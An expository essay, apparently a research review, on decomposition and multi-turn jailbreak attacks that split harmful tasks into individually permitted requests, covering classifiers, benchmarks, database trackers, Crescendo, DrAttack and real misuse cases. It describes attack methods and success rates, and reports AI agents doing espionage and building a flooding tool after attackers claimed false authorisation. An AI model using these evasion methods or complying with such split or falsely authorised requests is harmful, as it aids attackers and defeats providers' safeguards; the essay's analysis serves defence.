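# Multi-turn and decomposition attacks in which no single query or response is violating

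## Safety checks that judge one exchange at a time

In a decomposition attack, an attacker splits a harmful task into smaller requests to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and then combines the answers. The provider (the company that runs the model) would rightly permit each request. The requests may all be in one conversation, or they may go to separate conversations, separate accounts or different companies' models. An exchange is one request together with the model's response, and it is violating if the provider's policy forbids it when judged on its own. No exchange in a decomposition attack is violating. The harm comes from the combined answers, which may exist only on the attacker's computer.

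This is a problem because most of the protections around a language model return a verdict on one request or one response.

Part of the protection is inside the model. In addition to its general training, developers train it to decline requests for harmful help, which is called refusal training. The model then tends to answer or decline whatever the user has just asked. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) point out in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that less capable open models often come with weaker refusal training, and that anyone can remove more of it by fine-tuning (a further, cheaper round of training). So an attacker often has a choice between a very capable model that refuses and a weaker one that doesn't. A model's capability is separate from its willingness to help. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one underlying model that the company released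 as Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public, and as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners.

Most of the remaining protection comes from classifiers, smaller AI systems that sort text into allowed and not allowed. An input classifier checks the request; *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) is an open example. An output classifier checks the response. The one in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) takes a short policy statement, the user's prompt and the model's response, and estimates the probability that the response is unsafe, updating it with each token (roughly, a word fragment) the model generates. Its input includes nothing about the user's other requests. When a classifier flags a request or response, the system blocks the answer or, in Fable 5, passes the request to a less capable model.

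Anthropic's earlier classifiers checked requests and responses separately. Testers got past them by splitting the meaning between the two, so that the response looked innocent when checked without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced both classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that takes the request and response together as input. Testers had found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers. They found 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, which is less than half the rate. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but the drop is in the expected direction. The exchange classifier's input can also include earlier turns of the same conversation, but not other conversations, and its training data has only one label per exchange, harmful or not.

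Providers also look beyond the single exchange. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra reports training the model to refuse more widely for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. It also reports better behaviour when the danger comes from the broader context instead of an explicit request. Anthropic analyses patterns of misuse after the fact. These measures supplement a system in which the real-time decision to release an answer normally depends on the current exchange.

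Even a perfect reader couldn't sort many exchanges into harmful and harmless, because some requests are dual-use, meaning the same answer can serve good or bad ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. The chemistry is the same whoever asks about it. *HaloGuard 1.0* addresses this difficulty in whole categories, such as cyber abuse and self-harm, that contain both harmful and legitimate uses. Each of its rules lists the behaviour to block and the contexts to preserve, such as defensive analysis, journalism and victim support. This is sensible, but it means that a good classifier is supposed to let a lot of sensitive material through.

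A provider can block more queries, up to a whole subject. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. For a while, even the question "What is protein?" sent a user to a weaker model, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported. In August 2026 Anthropic cut these biology diversions by about 85%, but continued to divert requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Blocking a whole subject keeps that model from answering the separate questions that make up a decomposition attack, but it also keeps the model from helping everyone else who works in the field.

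### How a jailbreak benchmark keeps score

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a strategy for writing prompts, that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should have stopped. Researchers test for jailbreaks in a fairly settled way. They start from a list of harmful requests. An attack method turns each request into a prompt, the model responds, and a judge, often another language model, decides whether the response is harmful. The attack success rate is then

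attack success rate = (harmful requests on which the attack succeeds) ÷ (harmful requests attempted)

where everything depends on what the judge counts as success. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, describe two common criteria. One is whether the response opens with a phrase of compliance, which is crude. The other has a judge model score the response and counts any score above a threshold. Both give a yes or a no about a single output.

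Cunningham and colleagues used better criteria. They asked testers for a single strategy that would draw detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models wrote a marking scheme for each question, and a response counted as harmful if it met at least half as many points as the answer of a model with no safeguards. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it reached this threshold on more than five of the eight questions. The defences have improved a lot by measures of this kind. Anthropic reports that its first generation of classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It also reports that testers made 198,000 attempts on the latest system over more than 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability, but no strategy that worked on all eight questions. The latest system refuses only 0.05% of harmless queries.

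Those are strong results about jailbreaks, but whether they apply to other attacks depends on the threat model, which specifies who the attacker is, what the attacker can do and what counts as winning. In the usual jailbreak threat model, the attacker faces one model and wins by making it produce a forbidden text. Jones and colleagues define a different threat model, in which the attacker has a set of models and chooses a model and a prompt at each turn based on all the responses so far. The attacker wins by obtaining an output with some malicious property from any of the models within a fixed number of turns. Under those rules, the target model (the capable, safety-trained one whose answers the attacker wants) can supply the hard part of the job and still have an attack success rate of zero, which the benchmark would record as a perfect defence.

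### Salary totals and the tracker

Census agencies and database designers faced the same problem long before language models existed. Suppose a company lets staff query its payroll for statistics but keeps individual salaries private by permitting only totals over three or more people. Someone asks for the total of a group of ten and gets 520,000, then asks for the total of nine of those ten and gets 430,000. Both queries follow the rule, but subtracting one total from the other reveals that the tenth person earns 90,000. This is aggregation, in which permitted answers together disclose something that none of them discloses alone.

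*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that a database gains little protection by refusing queries about very large groups as well as very small ones. Under this stricter rule, a database of *n* people answers only about groups of at least *k* and at most *n* − *k*. The upper limit is meant to stop someone from subtracting the total for nearly everybody from the total for everybody, which gives the total for the few left out.

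Their example is a college with twelve employees and *k* = 2, so only questions about groups of two to ten people get an answer. The questioner wants the salary of Dodd, who they know is the only female professor of computer science. A direct question about her covers one person and gets no answer. But the questioner can ask for the total salary of the five women, which is $90,000, and of the four women who are not computer science professors, which is $75,000. The difference is Dodd's salary, $15,000. The second group is an "individual tracker", an idea the three took from earlier work by Jan Schlörer. Building this tracker requires some knowledge of Dodd, and each new target needs a new tracker.

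Their own addition, the "general tracker", removes that limit. It is any group *T* with at least 2*k* and at most *n* − 2*k* members; here the seven men will do. For a forbidden group *C* that is too small to ask about, the questioner computes

total(*C*) = total(*C* or *T*) + total(*C* or not *T*) − total(everyone)

where the total for everyone is just the men's total plus the women's. The two questions on the right count every employee once and the members of *C* one extra time. For Dodd the sum is 119,000 + 90,000 − 194,000, which is again 15,000. The same seven men work for anybody in the database, and a similar formula covers groups that are too large.

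Raising *k* is a poor defense. No general tracker exists once *k* exceeds a quarter of the database, but Denning and colleagues gave a two-group version that works up to a third, and individual trackers usually work beyond that. With *k* that high, the database rejects most of the queries it was built to answer. The variety that makes a database useful also exposes it to trackers, since Denning and colleagues proved that a general tracker always exists once the database has at least 4*k* records falling into 2*k* + 1 distinguishable classes.

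The size rule fails because it treats every question as the first. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton complained in *Secure Databases* (1979) that the access controls of their day had "no notion of a history of information already given out". Denning and Schlorer, in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983), describe an "audit expert" that Chin and Ozsoyoglu had designed to keep such a history for sums. It stores a table with one column per person and one row per answered question, using ones and zeros to mark who was in the group. Rows can be added and subtracted just as the answers can. The system refuses any new question that would make it possible to derive a row with a single 1, because that would expose somebody. In the payroll case, subtracting the row for nine people from the row for ten leaves such a row, so the second question gets no answer.

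The method did not catch approximate disclosure, and finding the largest set of statistics that one can safely release is NP-complete, which in practice means infeasible for large cases. It worked at all because the owner had a defined secret and a complete list of permitted queries. Denning and Schlorer take the secret to be any statistic about a group of one. Every query is a logical formula over a fixed set of attributes, and the answers combine by the rules of arithmetic. A language model provider has neither a defined secret nor a complete list of queries. Its users can ask anything that can be typed, the forbidden thing is a body of knowledge or a working artefact that can take endless forms, and there is no algebra for working out which paragraphs add up to it.

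### Mosaic prompts

The argument reached language models in 2023, by way of computer security. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, define a filter as a function that lets a text through if it belongs to a permitted set and otherwise swaps in a permitted one, such as a refusal. They then observe that a complex text *w* usually breaks down into simpler expressions and a structure that joins them, *w* = *S*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ). A user who knows the structure can ask for the expressions one at a time, each in a fresh conversation, and do the joining at home. They call this a mosaic prompt. Their examples are malicious programs whose component functions are ordinary code that any programmer might want. (The precedent they cite is a novel: Isaac Asimov had imagined robots, each forbidden to harm people, performing separate innocent-looking steps of a poisoning.)

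The same paper also argues that a filter can't reliably recognise disguised forbidden content, such as text in a cipher that only the user can decode. Mosaic prompts need no disguise. The filter checks each text without the structure or the other pieces, so the attack can succeed even if every text is classified correctly, and a better classifier of single texts wouldn't solve this.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the practical risk depends on what the user already knows. The user has to know the structure and which pieces to request. A model that will print any letter of the alphabet can in a sense be made to spell out any secret, but only by someone who already knows the secret and so gains nothing. They conclude that the risk needs to be assessed case by case. They also describe the one arrangement that would restore the database owner's position. If a model accepted only pre-approved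 inputs and returned only pre-approved outputs, it would amount to a large lookup table, and the provider could in principle check every combination of a bounded number of entries. The number of combinations would probably make this impractical, and few people would want the product. They prefer to treat the matter as ordinary security work, with access controls and monitoring of users. The paper shows that filters on single texts leave a gap, but it contains no experiment and does not establish how wide the gap is.

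Two 2024 papers measured decomposition attacks. Glukhov and colleagues automated the attack by having one language model write the sub-questions and assemble another model's replies. They scored it by how much the replies raised the attacker's confidence in the right answer to a hazardous question. They distinguish a "security adversary", who wins when a forbidden output appears, from an "inferential adversary", who wins by learning something. The usual attack success rate measures only the first kind of win. Jones and colleagues, who credit the 2023 argument, let the attacker give the easy but plainly malicious steps to a weak model that would not refuse them. They found that combining the weak model with a stronger one completed harmful tasks far more often than using either model alone.

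## Which multi-step attacks contain no violating piece

Researchers use "multi-turn attack" and "decomposition" loosely, and some of the best-known attacks with those names end in a response that the provider forbids. A decomposition attack in the strict sense meets four conditions: the model would refuse a direct request for the whole task, the provider's policy permits each piece judged alone, no single piece is enough to complete the task, and the combined answers are enough. The payroll example meets all four, with the single salary as the refused task and the two totals as the permitted pieces.

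Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, turn these conditions into something testable. They divide a task into operations, each a unit of functionality with its own automatic test. If *I* is the set of operations the task needs and *C*ᵢ is the set that the answer to request *i* supplies, the attack succeeds when

*I* ⊆ *C*₁ ∪ *C*₂ ∪ … ∪ *C*ₙ

although no single *C*ᵢ contains all of *I*. They also require that the attacker's own model can't finish the task without the protected service, since otherwise the service has added nothing that matters. The definition isn't empty. They built 91 tasks that language models refuse outright but that split into permitted requests, with 365 operations in all.

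To judge each piece alone, Sun and colleagues ask whether a classifier *should* allow the request, given no history and an account with a neutral record. So a forbidden request that a weak classifier allows doesn't count as a permitted piece. It's an ordinary error that a better classifier would fix. Some requests mean nothing alone, such as a request to write a paragraph "using it". It makes sense to judge these together with the response, because the response shows what "it" was.

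### Crescendo, human testers and DrAttack

An escalation attack leads a model over several turns from harmless requests to a response that is itself violating. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced the standard example, Crescendo, in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The attacker starts with a general question related to the forbidden subject, then keeps asking the model to build on its last answer. When the model refuses, the attacker withdraws that request and tries another.

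An experiment on why this works used the open model Llama 2 70B. The goal was to get it to write a paragraph containing a certain swear word by asking first for a history of English profanity, then for a history of the word, and then for a paragraph using it. Compliance was estimated from how likely the model was to open its reply with "Sure". After the first two requests, the model complied with the third 99.9% of the time. Without the first request, that fell to 17.3%. If the last request named the word instead of referring to the model's own text, compliance fell below 1%.

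An automated version of Crescendo, with GPT-4 as the attacker, attempted each of 50 harmful tasks ten times, with up to ten rounds per attempt. Against GPT-4, it succeeded in 56.2% of attempts and at least once on 98% of the tasks. Against Gemini Pro, it succeeded in 82.6% of attempts and at least once on every task. Those models are now old, but Crescendo has also worked against "circuit breakers", a defence that disrupts a model's internal states as it starts to produce harmful text. Circuit breakers had held a range of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to an average success rate of 3.8%. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), an automatic scorer counted 54.2% of automated Crescendo attacks on the same kind of defence as successes, though its judgments sometimes differed from the researchers'.

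The user's turns in a Crescendo attack can look entirely innocent. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that reads only the user's turns on 149 successful Crescendo conversations and 2,000 ordinary ones. When it scored one turn at a time, its probability of ranking an attack above an ordinary conversation was 0.50, no better than guessing. A better detector might do better. But the model's final response violates the policy regardless of what came before it, so Crescendo falls outside the strict definition.

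The same is true of most attacks that skilled people carry out by hand. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, gave experienced testers up to 30 minutes each to draw out 240 harmful behaviours from models with four different defences. An attempt counted as a success only if a second person and then a classifier judged the response harmful. On the three open defences, the testers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. On the fourth, where earlier attacks had a reported success rate of 0%, the testers reached 70.4%. Of the successful attacks, 91.62% took more than one turn. None of the defences included a separate output filter, so the study measures how well trained-in refusal holds up, not how many of the final responses a filter would have caught.

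*DrAttack* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) decomposes a sentence and leaves the task whole, although its full title includes the word "decomposition". It splits a forbidden request into phrases, presents them separately inside one prompt, and includes a harmless example that leads the model to put them back together as it answers. The phrases are harmless separately, as most words are. Human graders counted about 80% of the attacks on GPT-4 as successful. Each attack consists of one request and one response, which answers the original forbidden question.

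### How much a checker would have to read

In a real decomposition attack, the attacker splits the task itself across several questions. If they are all asked in one conversation, the transcript contains every answer, but if they are spread across conversations, no single transcript does. Sun and colleagues distinguish a linkable group, which is a set of requests the provider can tell belong together, from an access coalition, which is the person or group that receives the answers and can combine them. The two can differ because a coalition can use several accounts that the provider has no way to connect, and people who share an account may never combine their answers.

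We can sort these attacks with three tests, each using a hypothetical checker that never misjudges what it reads. The checkers differ only in how much they read: a perfect output filter reads one response at a time, a perfect conversation reader reads all the requests and responses in one conversation, and a perfect account reader reads every conversation on the account. An attack fails a test if the checker could refuse something before the attacker has everything the task needs.

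| Attack | Would a perfect output filter stop it? | Would a perfect reader of the conversation? | Would a perfect reader of the account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation (Crescendo) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden wording (DrAttack) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decomposition in one conversation | No | Yes, if the telling pieces are there | Yes, if the telling pieces are there |
| Decomposition across conversations on one account | No | No | Yes, if the telling pieces are there |
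| Decomposition across accounts or providers | No | No | No |

The strict definition covers the last three rows, where the output filter has nothing to block. The condition about telling pieces comes from the attack that Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt measured, in which the attacker uses a weak model for the plainly malicious steps. The conversation with the target model then contains only the difficult but benign steps. Even a perfect reader of that conversation would have no grounds to refuse, because many honest users need the same help.

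"Perfect" is also a strong assumption in the first two rows. Russinovich and colleagues ran Crescendo by hand on ten tasks against several public chatbots. They recorded only two cases, both on Google's Gemini, in which an output filter stepped in after the model had complied. They counted these as successes because the model had written the text, although a user would not have received it. They also point out that misinformation is hard for any filter to identify. A persuasive article on the wrong side of a scientific question may look much like an ordinary opinion piece.

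### When the last response is only slightly worse

Glukhov and colleagues argue that Crescendo, the human jailbreaks and DrAttack all need the target model to produce forbidden text, so an output filter could greatly limit them. They add that this text might break the rules without helping the person who extracts it.

The argument is easy to apply when the last response breaks sharply from the earlier ones, but in escalation it often doesn't. In *PsychoPass* (2026), for example, a judge model scores each Crescendo response from 0 to 1 for how fully it meets the attacker's goal, and the attack succeeds the first time a score crosses 0.8. Two nearly identical responses could score 0.79 and 0.81, and only the second would count as a success.

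Suppose a full answer to a forbidden question has ten points, and the policy forbids any response that gives five or more of them. In one conversation, the responses give points 1 to 3, then 1 to 4, then 1 to 5. The last response violates the policy, so the filter blocks it, but this withholds only the fifth point and the attacker keeps the first four. If four points are already dangerous, the provider has set the threshold too high, and that would be true even if the attacker asked only one question.

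In another conversation, the responses give points 1 to 4, then 5 to 7, then 8 to 10. No response contains five or more points, so the filter blocks nothing and the attacker gets all ten. This is a decomposition attack, though the transcript will look like an escalation attack if the later points are more sensitive than the earlier ones. One way to tell the two apart is to check whether the last response alone gives the attacker what they wanted, as it would in an escalation attack.

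Real transcripts can be a mix of both. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *MT-JailBench* that a model may refuse the final request after giving useful information along the way. They also tested how much the results of five multi-turn attacks depend on how strict the judging is, by counting a success only when three different judges agreed. Crescendo's success rate against GPT-4o fell from 74.2% to 64.8%. The rate for Foot-in-the-Door, which also escalates by small steps, fell from 86.8% to 17.6%. A lenient judge explains some of that drop, but it also means that many "successful" multi-turn conversations end in responses that competent judges disagree about. A benchmark that scores one response at a time cannot record what the attacker learned earlier in the conversation.

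Glukhov and colleagues are right about escalation as a type of attack, but their argument doesn't guarantee that an output filter will keep an escalating attacker from gaining anything.

### Extra turns or extra tries

A multi-turn attacker can send more messages than a single-turn attacker, and so has more chances to succeed by luck. This makes it unclear how much of these attacks' success comes from the conversation itself.

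The form of an attack seems to affect its success rate. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, wrote each jailbreak in both a single-turn and a multi-turn version and found that the two succeed at different rates. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested closed frontier models both ways for Cisco and found that using both tests ranks the models differently than either test alone. In *MultiBreak* (2026), with one attempt each, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8% over single prompts. However, that figure compares six messages with one, and it comes from the five categories where single prompts did worst and any other method would have the most room for improvement.

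The Crescendo results allow a rough comparison between a multi-turn attack and repeated tries of the many-shot jailbreak, a single very long prompt full of examples of a model complying with harmful requests. On GPT-4, ten many-shot tries succeeded at least once on 86% of the tasks, while a single Crescendo conversation of up to ten rounds succeeded 56.2% of the time. The figures were 88% and 82.6% on Gemini Pro, and 70% and 63.2% on 100 tasks from another benchmark. With roughly the same number of messages, then, the single-prompt attack did better each time, though Crescendo does better when it also gets ten runs. The comparison is unfair because the many-shot prompts were so long that they needed a special version of GPT-4, but it suggests that a good part of the multi-turn advantage comes from extra tries.

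Zhang and colleagues came to a similar view by limiting each attack to at most ten interactions, with three retries per turn and no restarts. Crescendo's success rate barely changed, but X-Teaming's fell from 56.6% to 31.8% against GPT-5, because X-Teaming normally can start over with a new strategy. They also found that rerunning Crescendo's one fixed strategy with some randomness eventually did about as well as trying a list of different strategies.

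Two further results are evidence against any single answer. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025), an adaptive multi-turn method did better than its single-turn counterpart on some tasks and models but not others, although later turns always uncovered some new failures. *APort Vault* (2026) covers attempts to get AI agents to make payments they shouldn't. Attacks using forged receipts succeeded in 1 of 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 of 2,183 multi-turn attempts, while the other families of attacks had success rates close to zero in both settings. An average over all the families would have shown a sizeable multi-turn effect that came from the forged receipts.

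Escalation and decomposition attacks also differ in what the earlier turns contribute. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) deleted the earliest requests from successful multi-turn attacks and ran the remaining ones word for word in a new conversation. On average, about half of the requests were enough to get equally far. Among two-turn attacks, more than half worked with the last request alone. As they point out, the attacker may still have needed the deleted turns to discover the later ones. Similarly, in *M2S*, Ha, Kim and colleagues rewrote human multi-turn jailbreaks as single prompts without losing their effect. The early turns in an escalation attack often help the attacker find later requests that work, and can then be dropped. In a decomposition attack, each answer supplies part of the finished product, and repeating the other questions can't replace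 a missing answer.

### When the AI system does the splitting

Some companies use a planning model that turns an employee's request into steps and hands each step to a separate AI agent. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, by Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, studies how one ordinary request can lead such a planner to produce a plan whose steps are harmful only together. In one case, an employee asks for live customer account figures on a cloud dashboard so that the board can see them on personal devices. The resulting plan is to extract the records, reformat them and publish them with an external refresh. Each step is routine office work, but together they put customers' personal data outside the company without the data protection agreement that company policy requires. No one has split up a harmful task to get past a filter, and the employee may have meant no harm.

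Ahad and colleagues ran 14 such requests from finance, security and personnel work through a simulated system. The input filter passed all 14 requests, and the two classifiers checking individual steps passed all 42 steps. Ten of the plans broke company policy. A weaker planner produced only five violating plans, partly because it often failed to produce any plan.

This looks like decomposition, but it's doubtful that the policy permits each step on its own, as the definition requires. When a language model worked through each plan in stages, it found a violation within a single step in all 14 cases, and Ahad and colleagues concede that none of their cases is pure. The same model also scored the steps separately, and in 12 of the 14 plans at least one step got 4 out of 5, the score at which a whole plan counted as violating. The model tends to over-flag, since it also flagged about a third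 of the versions written to comply with policy. Still, it seems likely that some of the steps passed because the classifiers misread them, which is the kind of error that the strict definition excludes. Other steps are harder to classify. Whether publishing to the dashboard breaks the rules depends on whether someone has signed an agreement, which can't be determined from that step alone.

The answer also depends on what counts as one exchange. If the exchange is the employee's request and the resulting plan, the plan is a single violating response, and a perfect output filter on the planner would stop it, as it would stop Crescendo. If each instruction to an agent is its own exchange, the case is closer to decomposition in one conversation, except that the company runs every part of the system and can read the whole plan before any agent acts.

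Ahad and colleagues propose a checker of this kind, a language model that reads the full plan before any agent starts work. It caught all ten violating plans, but a plan only counted as an attack if this same checker had called it unsafe, so it could hardly have missed one. A separate set of fixed rules, which track where data comes from and where it goes, caught nine of the ten and flagged none of eight harmless plans. This is a fairer test because the rules were not used to decide what counted as an attack.

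## Whether documented misuse fits the definition

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) calls decomposition attacks "common in practice" and gives two real examples, a bombing in Las Vegas and a scheme to win remote jobs under false identities. AI companies and security researchers have described other cases in which attackers divided up their work. Few of these cases clearly meet all four conditions of the strict definition. Some attackers also lied about having permission, and others didn't need to split the task because it already consisted of separate jobs.

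The closest fit is a case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), in which ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's direct requests for malicious code. The developer then asked for components, which OpenAI calls "building-block code", and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI judged that the components weren't malicious in themselves. It could see much of the work because the developer used only a few accounts and kept returning to the same code, but it couldn't see the assembly. It linked the accounts to criminal groups because the account owners had posted on Telegram about their activities, including evidence of them.

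Even this case doesn't clearly fit the definition. Some of the components, such as code for reading a browser's saved passwords, have legitimate uses but would make many reviewers uneasy, and another provider might well forbid them. OpenAI also found no evidence that its models gave the developer anything that public sources couldn't. Sun and colleagues' version of the definition requires that the attacker can't finish the task without the protected model, and the case doesn't show that. Although it is good evidence that an attacker turned to smaller requests after a refusal, it is weak evidence that the attacker gained a new ability by doing so.

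The same report describes a cluster of Korean-language accounts, many of them active in narrow time windows. Each account seemed to stick to one job, such as converting a browser extension or setting up a private network. This could be deliberate splitting across accounts or a team of specialists, and the provider would see much the same traffic either way. Some of the group's requests were for phishing emails, which a policy can forbid regardless of what the other accounts do.

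### Splitting a task and lying about permission

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. The group's software used the model Claude to divide each attack into small technical tasks and hand them to other instances of Claude. Each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". Humans chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

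So a language model split the attack into pieces, inside a system that people had built for the purpose. But the operators also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing their clients' defences, and Anthropic calls this role-play "the key" to getting Claude to take part. The operators probably would not have needed a cover story if every piece had been acceptable without explanation. They may have needed it mainly for the instance of Claude that did the planning, which had to know more about the attack than the instances that carried out the steps.

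The later steps, which included writing code to exploit weaknesses, trying stolen passwords and copying private data, are also hard to call permitted. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own systems, does all of these things legitimately, so whether the policy allows them depends on the owner's consent. Claude could not check that consent from the request.

A provider can counter splitting by putting the pieces back together to see the whole task. That may not expose a false claim of permission, because even a complete record of a break-in may leave open whether the owner agreed to it. In this campaign, the complete record would have helped with both problems, because a security firm is unlikely to be testing some 30 major companies and government agencies in several countries at once.

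Anthropic was unusually well placed to see that record. The planner and the workers both ran on Claude, whereas in the attack that Jones and colleagues measured, the orchestrator is a weak model that the attacker can run privately. The campaign was also noisy, with thousands of requests at its peak, several per second. Anthropic says that the sustained activity triggered detection, and that it then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) write in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that Anthropic identified the misuse by joining evidence from separate sessions. This description fits the ten-day investigation better than the initial detection.

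For *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, security researchers at Cisco Talos collected logs that AI coding tools had left on attackers' own machines. Such logs can show a project across several sessions, and sometimes across several companies' models, which no single provider can see.

Attackers in the logs rarely used sophisticated tricks. Most of the time they simply claimed to be authorised, and the model complied. Claiming to own the targeted equipment was among the most common methods. Other attackers described their work as a security competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. Some saved a blanket authorisation in the model's persistent memory so that they wouldn't have to argue for it again. Talos lists splitting work across sessions and files as another effective method, but gives no count for any of these methods. The headline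 of Mascellino (2026), *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, emphasises splitting more than the study does.

One of the logged attackers was building a tool for flooding websites with traffic and said it was for testing a home network. The model built the basic version and began to object once it became clear that the attacker was directing a large number of other people's devices, apparently nearly 2,000 Android televisions. By then the attacker had a working tool. The conversation took many turns, but the attacker got the tool by lying about its purpose, not by decomposing the task. Another attacker met refusals and switched to a model without safeguards, which complied. That also differs from decomposition, because the attacker no longer needed the model that had refused.

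The clearest case of splitting in the Talos study is Hephaestus, a toolkit whose operators compromised a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia. It divided each operation among more than a dozen specialised AI agents and 15 written procedures, and no agent had the full objective. Cisco Talos found little or no sign of resistance from the models. The operators also worded their instructions neutrally, so it's hard to tell how many requests were permissible on their own and how many only sounded harmless.

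### Tasks that come in pieces anyway

The job scheme that Brown and colleagues cite comes from OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (February 2025). The accounts' activity resembled schemes that Microsoft and Google had linked to North Korea, in which people take jobs at Western companies under false identities to earn money for the state. The account owners used OpenAI's models to write résumés and cover letters, to answer interview questions and, apparently after being hired, to write code and message colleagues. Honest applicants ask for the same help. Brown and colleagues treat getting the job under a fake identity as the harmful task and the letters and interview answers as its benign parts.

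Other requests look bad even on their own, and a provider could reasonably refuse some of them without seeing any of the résumés. The account operators also invented people to serve as references and made up excuses for avoiding video calls or for logging in from unauthorised countries. OpenAI's second *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025), published in June, adds requests for help making a company laptop appear to be in the right country and getting around its security software.

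The applicants also didn't need to split the task, because employers already ask for a résumé, a letter and an interview separately. OpenAI does not report that anyone asked for the whole fraud and was refused. The four conditions don't include motive, so a task that arrives in pieces can still meet them. But this kind of case can't show that attackers split tasks in order to get past safeguards.

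The provider faces a similar problem in both situations. In the June scheme, OpenAI identified core operators, who automated résumés and recruited helpers, and probable contractors, who filled in applications and asked about their pay. Someone reading only a contractor's account would have seen a person applying for jobs. OpenAI recognised the February accounts by comparing their behaviour with patterns that Microsoft and Google had published, and it banned dozens of them. It says it saw only a small part of that scheme, but that the June group's use of AI at every step gave it a view of the entire workflow.

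Brown and colleagues' other example is harder to accept. On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas just before the vehicle exploded, injuring seven people. Michigan Public (2025) reported that he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. According to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*, he also looked into how much explosive he would need and how to buy a phone without identifying himself.

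Brown and colleagues write that he asked such things "rather than directly asking how to build a bomb". That wording is accurate but suggests that he was avoiding a refusal, and none of these accounts gives evidence of that. TechSpot reported that he asked the questions over about an hour. People planning almost anything ask about one detail at a time, and someone arranging a legal fireworks display or a day at a shooting range might ask several of the same questions. Depending on its wording, the question about quantity may have been violating by itself, in which case the example would not fit the definition for a different reason.

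It is also unclear how much the answers contributed. TechSpot called ChatGPT instrumental in making the explosion succeed. OpenAI told CBS News that the model had given information already public on the internet and had warned against illegal activity. At that point, investigators had not determined what set off the explosion. Experts interviewed for the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) disagreed about how worrying the model's role was.

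This evidence fits ordinary information-seeking that looks sinister in hindsight better than it fits decomposition. Police learned of the questions only after the explosion, when they already knew what the answers were for. Someone reading the entire hour of questions beforehand might have noticed that they covered both explosives and an anonymous phone, but would have had to weigh that against all the harmless people who ask about either.

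### Copying a model through ordinary questions

In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Companies legitimately distill their own models, but a competitor can secretly distill someone else's. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Plenty of customers write prompts like that, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations on this one arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

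The numbers have since grown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. It also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude and saved the answers for training, with Moonshot relaying almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. The relayed requests came from real users with their own purposes, so even a perfect reader couldn't have told most of them from normal use by their content.

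In many of the other requests, Alibaba's system added a fixed instruction to make Claude write out its reasoning, which Anthropic tries to withhold from competitors. A classifier could in principle recognise that instruction in a single exchange. Alibaba's campaign, the largest on record, is therefore not purely a case of harm through volume, although its volume made it valuable.

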